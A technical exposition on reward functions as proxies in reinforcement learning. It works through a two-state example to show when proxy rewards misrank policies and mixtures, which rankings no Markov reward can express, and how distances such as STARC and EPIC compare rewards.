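Suppose first that C ranks between A and B, possibly tied with one of them. Let p = [u(C) − u(A)] / [u(B) − u(A)]. Then the mixture (1−p)A + pB has the same u as C, so the two are tied. They therefore also have the same v. Since v is mixture-linear, v(C) = v(A) + p·[v(B) − v(A)], and substituting p gives the formula.

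If C is better than B, the same argument works with B in the middle. B ties with the mixture (1−q)A + qC, where q = [u(B) − u(A)] / [u(C) − u(A)]. Therefore v(B) − v(A) = q·[v(C) − v(A)], and dividing by q gives the formula again. If C is worse than A, then A ties with a mixture of C and B, and the same steps give the formula. In every case, v is k times u plus a constant, so it is a positive affine transformation of u. Fishburn's proof has the same three cases.

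### A proxy that is right about every sure option

A proxy can rank every option correctly and still rank lotteries over those options incorrectly. Take three options with true values 0, 1 and 3 and proxy values 0, 2 and 3. Both sets of values put the options in the same order. A lottery with an even chance of the first or third option has a true expected value of 1.5, which is higher than the second option's true value of 1. The lottery's expected proxy value is also 1.5, but the second option's proxy value is 2, so the proxy ranks the second option above the lottery.

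The proxy misranks other lotteries in the same way. If a lottery gives the third option with probability p and the first with probability 1−p, it is worth 3p under both the truth and the proxy. It is truly better than the second option when p is above 1/3, but the proxy ranks it higher only when p is above 2/3, so the ranking is reversed for every p between the two. When p is just below 2/3, the proxy ranks a lottery truly worth almost 2 below an option truly worth 1.

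Such a disagreement can arise only with three or more options. If two options differ in value and the proxy ranks them correctly, a positive affine transformation can always turn the proxy values into the true ones. With three options, the relative size of the gaps between values also matters. In this example, the upper gap is twice the lower one in the true values but half the lower one in the proxy values.

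The same thing happens in the two-state process if the designer overlooks only the reward of 1 for moving from state 1 to state 0. The proxy values of π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁ and π₁₀ are then 0, 1, 3.5 and 4, which puts them in the true order. But a mixture that follows π₁₀ with probability 0.2 and π₀₀ otherwise has a true value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, more than the true value of π₀₁, which is 1. The mixture's proxy value is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than the proxy value of π₀₁, which is also 1.

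Agreement on the ranking of separate options does not rule out this error, but agreement on the ranking of all their mixtures would, because it fixes the values except for the choice of zero and unit. In sequential problems, different reward functions can still produce the same values. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) raises a similar problem for language models trained on people's choices between two answers, where correcting a dangerous medical error and polishing the style each count as one win.

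### Do preferences have distances?

The representation theorems show what follows if a ranking satisfies certain axioms, but critics have long doubted that human sensations and preferences have the structure those axioms require. One member of the British committee held that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add sensations. Stevens replied that measurement does not depend on physical addition. He noted that with three suitably built balances, one could make a set of standard weights without putting two weights in the same pan.

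Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has raised a different objection since the 1990s. He argues that it is an empirical hypothesis that an attribute has quantitative structure, and that psychologists have seldom tested it. Stevens's broad definition made the test seem unnecessary, because under it any consistent rule for assigning numerals counts as measurement.

The representational theory partly answers this objection, since its axioms state what must be true of people's comparisons for the numbers to have a given meaning. The handbook chapter *Representational measurement theory* accepts that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but denies that sound psychological measurement is therefore impossible. It presents the theory as a way of adapting those models. Some axioms are easier to test than others. A single pair of choices can contradict independence,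 but no finite number of choices can refute continuity, because a still smaller probability always remains untried.

Independence does not survive its tests well. In a pair of choices due to the economist Maurice Allais, the first is between

- $500,000 for certain, and
- a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

- an 11% chance of $500,000, and
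- a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

People often take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. No expected utility fits both answers. Subtracting the shared 89% chance of $500,000 from the first choice leaves

0.11·u($500,000) > 0.10·u($2,500,000) + 0.01·u($0).

Subtracting the shared 89% chance of nothing from the second leaves the opposite inequality.

Fishburn reports that Allais took this as evidence against independence, while the statistician Leonard Savage expected many people to revise their choices once they noticed the conflict. The disagreement is about whether the axioms describe how people choose or how they ought to choose. In a survey of such theories, Fishburn acknowledges "abundant evidence" that people violate the assumptions, but says many writers still consider these theories the most satisfactory guide to how one should decide.

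Ordinalist economists object to the distances themselves. In the Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory*, Murray Rothbard argues that a choice can show only which alternative someone prefers, not by how much, and that there is no unit for measuring the amount. The builder's choices answer part of this objection, because each tie is a fact about ordering, and together the ties yield ratios of differences without any natural unit.

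Fishburn gives ordinalists a good reply by pointing out that any strictly increasing function of u, such as its cube, ranks the lotteries just as well as u does, though the cube for a mixture is generally not the average of the cubes for its parts. The ranking of mixtures therefore yields an interval scale only if we require the number for a mixture to be the average of the numbers for its parts. An ordinalist can accept u as a convenient summary of someone's choices among gambles and still deny that it measures how strongly they want a sure thing.

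The value of a policy is defined as its expected total reward, so comparing policies by a reward function always involves averaging. If a true reward function exists, the relative sizes of the differences between its values affect how it ranks mixtures, and a proxy must preserve those relative sizes to rank all mixtures correctly. The doubts about human preferences concern whether a reward function can express what people want in the first place.

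Even the order axiom is open to doubt. Suppes and Zinnes describe a listener who judges tone A as loud as tone B and tone B as loud as tone C, but finds A definitely louder than C. Denti gives a version with money. If indifference is transitive, someone who is indifferent between any two sums that differ by a tiny amount must also be indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

People may also be unable to rank some pairs. A single function cannot represent such an incomplete ranking, but a set of functions sometimes can. In that case, A is at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a number. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) studies when a ranking that respects mixing can be represented this way by mixture-linear functions. Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom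 is enough if the space has countably many dimensions, but not if it has uncountably many. The visit counts of a finite decision process have finitely many dimensions, so the axiom is enough for rankings of them. Any function in the set can then serve as a proxy without reversing a strict preference, although it also ranks pairs that the person left unranked.

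## Rankings that no reward function can express

If no reward function produces the ranking the designer wants, every reward proxy gets some comparison wrong. This can happen with only four policies and no ties.

### One equation and twelve orderings

In the two-state process, adding the visit counts of π₀₀ and π₁₁ gives (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5). Adding 1.5 times the counts of π₀₁ to 0.5 times the counts of π₁₀ gives the same four numbers. Value is linear in the visit counts, so every reward function satisfies

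J(π₀₀) + J(π₁₁) = 1.5·J(π₀₁) + 0.5·J(π₁₀).

Under the true reward, for instance, both sides equal 4.

Suppose a designer wants the agent to take the same action in both states but doesn't mind which, much as a driver should keep to the same side of the road on every street. The designer then ranks the constant policies, π₀₀ and π₁₁, above the other two. No reward function can produce this ranking, because the left side of the equation would have to be more than twice the larger of J(π₀₁) and J(π₁₀), while the right side is at most twice the larger. For the same reason, no reward function can rank both constant policies below the other two.

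These two cases account for eight of the 24 strict orderings of the four policies. The equation also rules out the four orderings in which constant and non-constant policies alternate and π₀₁ is first or last. If π₀₁ is first, π₁₀ is third. One constant policy is then worse than π₀₁ and the other is worse than π₁₀, so the left side is less than J(π₀₁) + J(π₁₀). The right side is greater than that sum because it gives extra weight to π₀₁, the better of the two. If π₀₁ is last, both inequalities reverse.

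The other twelve orderings all occur. Let the reward be *a* for moving from state 0 to state 1, *b* for moving from state 1 to state 0, and zero for staying. The table gives the values of the four policies for six choices of *a* and *b*.

| a | b | π₀₀ | π₀₁ | π₁₁ | π₁₀ | From worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁, π₁₀ |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | π₀₁, π₀₀, π₁₁, π₁₀ |
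| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | π₀₁, π₁₁, π₀₀, π₁₀ |
| −1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | π₁₁, π₀₁, π₀₀, π₁₀ |
| −2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | π₁₁, π₀₁, π₁₀, π₀₀ |
| −3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | π₁₁, π₁₀, π₀₁, π₀₀ |

Changing the signs of a and b reverses each ordering, which gives the other six. Skalse and colleagues found the same twelve by computer.

Geometry also explains the number twelve. In the coordinates of the kite, every reward function gives a value of ax + by plus a constant. The arrow (a,b) points in the direction in which value rises fastest. Two policies tie when the arrow is at right angles to the line joining them, which happens twice in a full turn. There are six pairs of policies, and no two of the joining lines are parallel, so the ties occur at twelve different directions and divide the circle into twelve ranges. The ordering stays the same within each range and changes at the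 boundaries, where two policies next to each other in the ordering swap places.

In larger processes, reward functions can produce a much smaller share of the orderings. For example, a process with three states and two actions has eight deterministic policies, which can be strictly ordered in 40,320 ways. The policies' visit counts lie in a three-dimensional space, so reward functions can produce at most 646 of these orderings, according to a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1967.

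### Searching for a reward

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all rank above the rest
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

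An ordering of trajectories can express a task such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach a halfway point within twenty".

A reward function can make any single deterministic policy optimal by giving 0 for each action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. But the rest of the ranking also matters, because training may not find the optimal policy.

For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some task has no suitable reward. One of their counterexamples involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Their visit counts are equal, so no reward can separate them. This matters little because the two policies never behave differently. In the other counterexample, the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states. The equation above already rules out a suitable reward for the two-state process,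 and Abel and colleagues show that none exists even if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

We can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If only two policies are acceptable and a reward function ranks them above the rest, the better one is optimal. If the two differ in more than one state, the first change on the path from the other policy to the optimal one produces an unacceptable policy that is at least as good as an acceptable one. This contradicts the ranking, so no reward function can express it.

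Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It computes the visit counts of the relevant policies and treats the rewards as unknowns. Each requirement that π rank above π′ becomes the linear inequality

J(π) ≥ J(π′) + ε,

and a standard method, linear programming, finds the rewards within fixed bounds that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards express the task, and if it is zero, no reward does.

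When the task is given as a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them only with unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because a path of successive improvements from any other unacceptable policy must pass through one of these before reaching the acceptable set. The running time is polynomial in the size of the task description. If rewards may take only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely.

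When the algorithm fails on a strict ordering, it is always because some mixture of policies has the same visit counts as another mixture that the ordering requires to be worse. This follows from a basic theorem about linear inequalities. In the two-state process, where the designer wants a constant policy, an even mixture of π₀₀ and π₁₁ has the same visit counts as a mixture of π₀₁ and π₁₀ with weights 0.75 and 0.25.

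Such failures also occur in randomly generated examples. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets with a suitable reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues ask what a designer's preferences must be like for a reward to express them. They examine the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. They start from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries on histories.

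If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u on histories whose average ranks the lotteries. A reward then always exists, because we can define the reward for a step as the rise in u that the step causes. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. It requires that for every first step t and any continuations A and B,

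u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary with the step t. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. The first gives "t, then A" with probability 1/(1+γ(t)) and B otherwise, and the second is the same with A and B swapped.

If B is the empty history, with utility set to zero, the axiom's equation becomes u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A), so u(t) is a Markov reward for step t. Applying the equation repeatedly to A gives the whole discounted sum. Conversely, any preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms. The usual fixed discount factor requires γ(t) to be the same for every step.

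*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) assumes a weaker condition, that earlier events never change the preference between two continuations. It finds that each step may then need both a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows.

The completeness axiom excludes goals that leave some options unranked, and the transitivity axiom excludes goals that rank options in a cycle. Cycles seem odd in one person's goal, but they can arise when we pool many people's judgements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example.

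Continuity excludes absolute priorities, such as the lexicographic ordering of the kite. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a safety example in which one outcome is so bad that any lottery that risks it is worse than every safe lottery. With finitely many policies, a single reward can express this preference if its penalty for the bad outcome is large enough. But if policies can be mixed, the probability of the bad outcome can be made so small that no fixed penalty is enough.

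Independence excludes many goals with constraints. Suppose that switching states causes wear, and the designer wants the highest true value among policies that make at most 1 discounted switch on average. Any policy within the limit ranks above any policy that exceeds it. π₁₀ makes 2 switches, so it ranks below π₀₀, which makes 0.5. But the preference reverses when each is mixed evenly with π₀₁, which never switches. The mixture with π₁₀ makes exactly 1 switch, so both mixtures are within the limit, and it ranks higher because its value is 3, compared with 0.75 for the mixture with π₀₀. The four deterministic policies alone rank, from worst to best, π₁₀, π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁, which is still one of the twelve rankings that a reward can express.

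The fifth axiom excludes goals in which the past changes what is desirable next. The designer who wants the same action in both states prefers action 0 in state 1 after seeing action 0 in state 0, but prefers action 1 after seeing action 1. Discounting can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues attribute Abel and colleagues' second counterexample to a violation of this axiom. The unreachable-state example violates the earlier assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce.

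### Several objectives, risk and possibilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply the question to three common classes of goals. In the first, a rule ranks policies by their values J₁ to Jₖ under several reward functions. They prove that if any single reward function expresses this ranking, a weighted sum of the original ones does too. The rule must tie policies that agree on all k values, so a policy's value under the single reward depends only on those k values. That value is also linear in the policy's visit counts, so it must be a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ, plus a constant.

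No reward function can rank policies by their worst result, because it can't give a mixture of two policies a higher value than both of them. Suppose the designer counts switches in each direction and ranks policies by the smaller count. π₀₀ and π₁₁ both score 0, because each switches in only one direction. An even mixture of them makes 0.25 switches each way, so it scores 0.25 and ranks above both.

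The second class concerns risk. Many people would rather have a sure 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this caution by applying a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that for a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards can rank all conceivable trajectories the same way only if their totals differ by a positive affine transformation. So no Markov reward can have a total equal to, say, the logarithm of another reward's total.

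The result covers all conceivable trajectories, many of which may be impossible in a given environment. If each state has only one path leading to it, the state determines the total so far, and a reward can express any attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate accept this exception but consider it of little use, because designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

The third class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, since the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward expresses it in every environment. In the two-state process, entering state 1 violates the task only if the agent cannot leave. This limitation is weaker than the others and affects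 designers who do not know the environment, or who want the same reward to work after the environment changes.

### What memory repairs

The obvious reply to many of these examples is to let the reward depend on more of the past, or equivalently to add the relevant part of the past to the state. In the two-state process, suppose the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in a state it has just switched into. π₀₀ and π₁₁ then each have value 0.25, while π₀₁ and π₁₀ have value 0, because π₀₁ never switches and π₁₀ never stays. This reward ranks the constant policies above the other two, which no Markov reward on the original two states could do.

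The repair has a side effect. Once the state includes the past, policies can use it too. Let M be the policy that switches at the first step and then stays put. Together, π₀₀ and π₁₁ produce the same histories, with the same probabilities, as π₀₁ and M together. For every reward, however much it remembers,

J(π₀₀) + J(π₁₁) = J(π₀₁) + J(M).

So if both constant policies are better than π₀₁, M must be better than both. But M takes different actions in the same state at different times, which is not what the designer wanted. Abel and colleagues ask the more general question of whether the state space must change along with a history-dependent reward.

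Adding memory to the state also lets a reward function express preferences about risk. If the state includes the total so far, the reward for a step can be the rise in a concave function of that total, adjusted for discounting. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, cite Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) on "stock-augmented" methods, which allow goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Including the total makes the state space much larger, since the total can take many values.

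Some attitudes to risk still cannot be expressed this way. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a random first reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is a high average total, with a penalty for variance. If the two first rewards are equally likely and the penalty is 3 times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward guarantees a total of 1, so it scores 1.

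Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and propose adding information to the state. A reward function can then express the best policy, but not the whole ranking. With the same penalty, a sure total of 0 scores 0, a sure total of 2 scores 2, and an even chance of either scores 1 − 3 = −2. The mixture ranks below both of its parts, which violates independence, and adding information to the state cannot change that.

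Any reward that depends on the whole history still values a mixture at the average of its parts' values, so it can repair violations of the fifth axiom but not of the other four. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying goals and identifies several goals that even arbitrary functions of whole trajectories cannot express. One is to make an event happen with probability at least 0.5, with no preference for any higher probability. Policies that achieve 0.6 and 0.8 tie, and both beat one that achieves 0.4. But an even mixture of the 0.4 and 0.8 policies achieves 0.6, so it ties with the 0.8 policy, whereas averaging would place it between the two.

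Subramani and colleagues consider reward machines, which choose the reward based on a limited number of facts about the past and can express even fewer goals. With discounting, a slight change in a policy changes its value only slightly. Suppose the goal is to start in state 0 and eventually visit state 1. A policy that switches states with probability 0.001 at every step will almost surely succeed, as will a policy with any smaller positive probability, but a policy that never switches will fail. A function of the whole infinite trajectory can express this jump from failure to success, but a reward machine cannot.

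### Preferences with gaps

Incomplete preferences are different, because a reward can agree with every comparison they include. Suppose a designer of the two-state process likes switches in both directions but will not trade one kind for the other. One policy is then better than another only if it has at least as many switches in each direction and more in at least one. π₁₀ ranks first, π₀₁ ranks last, and π₀₀ and π₁₁ are not ranked against each other.

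Giving π₀₀ and π₁₁ the same reward value would not represent the designer's inability to rank them. If the two were tied, any improvement to π₁₁ would make it better than π₀₀. Mixing in a 10% chance of π₁₀ improves π₁₁, but the designer still cannot rank the mixture against π₀₀, because the mixture switches less often from state 1 to state 0.

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann showed that if preferences of this kind satisfy a mild form of continuity and there are finitely many outcomes, some expected utility function respects every strict preference and every indifference. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that under independence and a stronger continuity condition, a set of such functions represents the preferences exactly. In the example, the two switch counts form such a set.

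Any reward with a and b both positive agrees with all this designer's preferences, but two such rewards can rank π₁₁ and π₀₀ in opposite orders. With a = 2 and b = 1, π₁₁ ranks above π₀₀, and with a = 1 and b = 2 it ranks below. Optimising either reward therefore decides between two policies that the designer left unranked.

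## Reward functions that rank all policies alike

Very different reward functions can rank all policies in exactly the same order. In the two-state process, the true rewards for the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 4, 1 and 1. A proxy could instead give 1, 7, −2 and 0, so that moving from state 1 to state 0 has a negative reward rather than a positive one. The proxy value of π₀₀ is still 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, the same as its true value, and the other three policies also keep their true values of 1, 3.5 and 5. In the coordinates of the kite, both rewards give J = 1 + 5x − y, so every randomised policy and every mixture also has the same value under both.

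In a fixed environment where the agent can reach every state, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over successor states turns one into the other. This is a theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Three changes that preserve the ranking

To define the changes, we let the reward R(s,a,s′) depend on the next state s′ as well.

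- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.
- *Potential shaping* assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′.
- *Successor redistribution* changes how the reward for an action depends on the next state, but keeps the average reward for each state and action the same.

Scaling multiplies every policy's value by the same constant, so it can't change the ranking. Redistribution doesn't change any policy's value. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible step by any amount.

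Shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. Over a whole trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, it adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. After n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers each policy's value by the average potential of the starting state. Since the policy has no influence on where the process starts, this amount is the same for all policies. (For a language model the starting state is the prompt, so shaping can shift the reward by a different amount for each prompt.)

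We can find the potential that links the two rewards in the example. The proxy minus the true reward is 1 for staying in state 0, 3 for switching from state 0 to state 1, −3 for switching back, and −1 for staying in state 1. Staying in state 0 gives the equation 0.5Φ(0) − Φ(0) = 1, so Φ(0) = −2. Staying in state 1 gives 0.5Φ(1) − Φ(1) = −1, so Φ(1) = 2. These potentials also fit the two switches, because 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3 and 0.5 × (−2) − 2 = −3. The process starts in each state with probability one half, so the average starting potential is 0 and each policy has the same value under both rewards.

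### Why no other change works

If R₁ and R₂ rank all policies identically, the values under R₂ must be a positive constant times the values under R₁, plus another constant. This follows from the uniqueness argument for mixtures, which applies because value is linear in the visit counts and the visit counts fill a convex region. Scaling accounts for the first constant and shaping for the second, because giving every state the same potential shifts all values equally.

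We still need to show that two rewards with identical values for every policy differ only by shaping and redistribution. Redistribution lets us replace each reward by its average over next states, which leaves |S||A| numbers. The difference between the two rewards must have value zero for every policy. Because the region of visit counts has |S|(|A|−1) dimensions, this requirement gives |S|(|A|−1) + 1 independent equations, which leave |S| − 1 of the |S||A| numbers free.

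Potentials whose average at the start is zero also have |S| − 1 free numbers. Each produces a difference that meets the requirement, and no two produce the same difference, because the shaping terms from state s onwards add up to −Φ(s). Shaping therefore accounts for every solution. The two-state process has four rewards and three equations, so the rewards that give every policy its true value are (0, 4, 1, 1) plus any multiple of (1, 3, −3, −1).

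The theorem holds for the set of all policies but not for the four deterministic policies alone, because a range of reward functions can rank those four in the same strict order. On the set of all policies, even the weaker requirement that no two policies swap order allows only these same changes, unless one of the rewards is trivial.

### Preserving only the best policies

Many more changes preserve the best policies without preserving the rest of the ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when there is a function ψ on states such that, for every state s and action a,

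E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. Here E is the average over next states. The inequality makes ψ(s) the highest value that the agent can obtain from s under R₂. To construct such a reward, we can choose any ψ, set the rewards of the optimal actions to produce equality, and penalise each other action by any positive amount.

For example, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for each switch between the two states and 0 for staying. With ψ = 2 in both states, switching gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and staying gives 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so switching is always optimal, as it is under the true reward. But the proxy gives π₀₀ a value of 0.5 and π₀₁ a value of 0, which reverses their order under the true reward.

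The kite shows how much larger this class is. Only one direction of the arrow (a,b) gives the full ranking, but π₁₀ is the only best policy for every direction within a range of about 143 degrees.

The difference matters in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. Perfect behaviour usually reveals only which policies are best, but imperfect behaviour can reveal more. In a common model, the probability that a person takes an action rises exponentially with the action's long-run value. If the model is correct, unlimited data determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and therefore the whole ranking. Real behaviour is unlikely to fit the model exactly, and even a small error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

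### The same rewards in another environment

Scaling preserves the ranking of policies in any environment. Potential shaping does so for any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same, but successor redistribution does so only for the transition probabilities used to compute the averages.

Suppose the actions in the two-state process swap effects, so that action a now leads to state 1−a. The table gives the new values of the four policies under the true reward, the proxy (1, 7, −2, 0), and a second proxy (−1, 1, 4, 2). The second proxy subtracts (1, 3, −3, −1) from the true reward instead of adding it, so it also gives every policy its true value in the original process.

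| Policy | New behaviour | True value | Value under (1, 7, −2, 0) | Value under (−1, 1, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ | always goes to state 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 5.5 |
| π₀₁ | switches at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π₁₁ | always goes to state 0 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| π₁₀ | stays where it starts | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first proxy swaps π₀₀ and π₀₁ in the ranking. The second ranks π₀₀ first, although its true value is 1.5 and that of the best policy is 6.5. Both proxies were perfect before the change, and no test in the original process could have distinguished them from the true reward.

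The error arises because the proxies assign each state and action a fixed number, which includes the potential of the state the action used to lead to. If they instead added 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for the state actually reached, all four policies would have their true values in the reversed process too. A proxy that depends only on the state and action therefore combines shaping with redistribution, and the redistribution doesn't carry over to the reversed process.

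Even a small change in the environment can cause such errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward could give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another could give −1 for the first and 2 for each of the others, so both average 1. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always lands directly to the right, where the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −1. The paper proves that if the transition probabilities change at all, rewards that agreed perfectly before the change can give opposite rankings after it.

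A change in the discount factor can do the same. If we raise γ from 0.5 to 0.9 in the original two-state process, the true values of π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁ and π₁₀ become 0.5, 5, 11.5 and 25. Their values under the proxy (1, 7, −2, 0) become 8.5, 5, 3.5 and 25, so the proxy now reverses the order of the three worst policies.

These are worst cases. A very small change in the environment reverses large differences in value only if the shaping or redistribution terms are very large. A designer who can rule out such terms can expect less damage, but agreement in the original environment does not rule them out.

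### Measuring distance

If two rewards do not agree exactly, we may still want to know how close their rankings are. Comparing the rewards entry by entry doesn't work, because equivalent rewards can be far apart and opposite ones close together. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that first remove the differences that don't affect the ranking. The calculation has three steps:

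1. Canonicalise: use shaping and redistribution to replace each reward with a standard representative of its class.
2. Normalise: divide the result by its size, so that scaling makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

One way to canonicalise a reward function is to use any fixed policy's value from each state as the potential. In the two-state process, take π₀₁, which stays where it starts. Shaping then makes the rewards for staying 0. The true reward and the proxy (1, 7, −2, 0) both become (0, 5, −1, 0), so the distance between them is 0. The faulty proxy from the first section, (0, 0, 1, 1), becomes (0, 1, −1, 0). If we divide each result by its length and take half the straight-line distance, the faulty proxy is about 0.29 from the true reward.

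On this scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes rewards with a distance near 0.5 as being at right angles, and so unrelated, but its formula gives about 0.71 for right angles.

The distance also limits how much true value a proxy can lose. Suppose the proxy ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. The loss from switching from π₁ to π₂ is then at most

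U · (highest true value − lowest true value) · d,

where d is the distance and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. To prove this, Skalse and colleagues first show that if two normalised rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same value under both. If those values never differ by more than u, the true value of π₁ is at most u above its proxy value, which is no higher than the proxy value of π₂, which is at most u above the true value of π₂. The switch therefore loses at most 2u.

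The worst-case loss also has a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller positive constant L in place of U. The proxy always permits some switch that loses at least this much. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. Any other distance with both bounds differs from this one by at most constant factors.

The constants matter, though. The faulty proxy gives both π₁₀ and π₀₁ a value of 1, so switching from the first to the second doesn't change the proxy value but lowers the true value from 5 to 1. True values range from 0.5 to 5, so a distance of 0.29 allows a loss of 89% of the range. The upper bound from the proof doesn't help here, because with these numbers it is more than twice the range, and no loss can exceed the range.

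### What EPIC can miss

An earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), does not require any knowledge of the transition probabilities. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed it to compare rewards without training an agent on them. Training is expensive and shows only how the agent behaves in one environment. EPIC replaces each reward with

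R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. The result is the same for any two rewards that differ only by shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a sample of steps, and the distance is √[(1−ρ)/2].

If the sample covers every conceivable step, an EPIC distance of zero means that the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, so they rank all policies identically under any transition probabilities. A STARC distance of zero doesn't guarantee this. With uniform sampling, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the proxy (1, 7, −2, 0) is about 0.22. The difference it detects doesn't affect the ranking of policies in the original process but does after the reversal.

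In a known environment, however, the EPIC distance between two rewards can be positive even when they rank all policies identically. Suppose one reward gives 1 if a certain action leads back to the same state and 0.5 if it leads to a second state. Another reward swaps these two numbers, and both give 0 for everything else. Whatever the transition probabilities, policies earn more under both rewards by taking that action more often, so the two rewards always rank policies identically despite the positive EPIC distance between them.

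The opposite error, a small distance between rewards that rank policies differently, is more dangerous. In the original two-state process, the true reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders. Moving from state 0 to state 1 with action 0 is impossible, so adding a reward of 100 for that move to both functions leaves their rankings opposite. But with uniform sampling, the EPIC distance between them is then only about 0.04, because the shared reward dominates the correlation.

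Gleave and colleagues do prove a bound on the loss from using the proxy's best policy instead of the truly best one. It is

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1−γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function, and K is larger if the sample covers the steps that the two policies take less well. Skalse and colleagues extend a bound of this kind to every pair of policies, but they object to measuring the loss against ‖R‖. In the example above, the impossible reward of 100 makes ‖R‖ large without changing the range of true values. The bound still holds, but it allows the proxy to lose the whole range.

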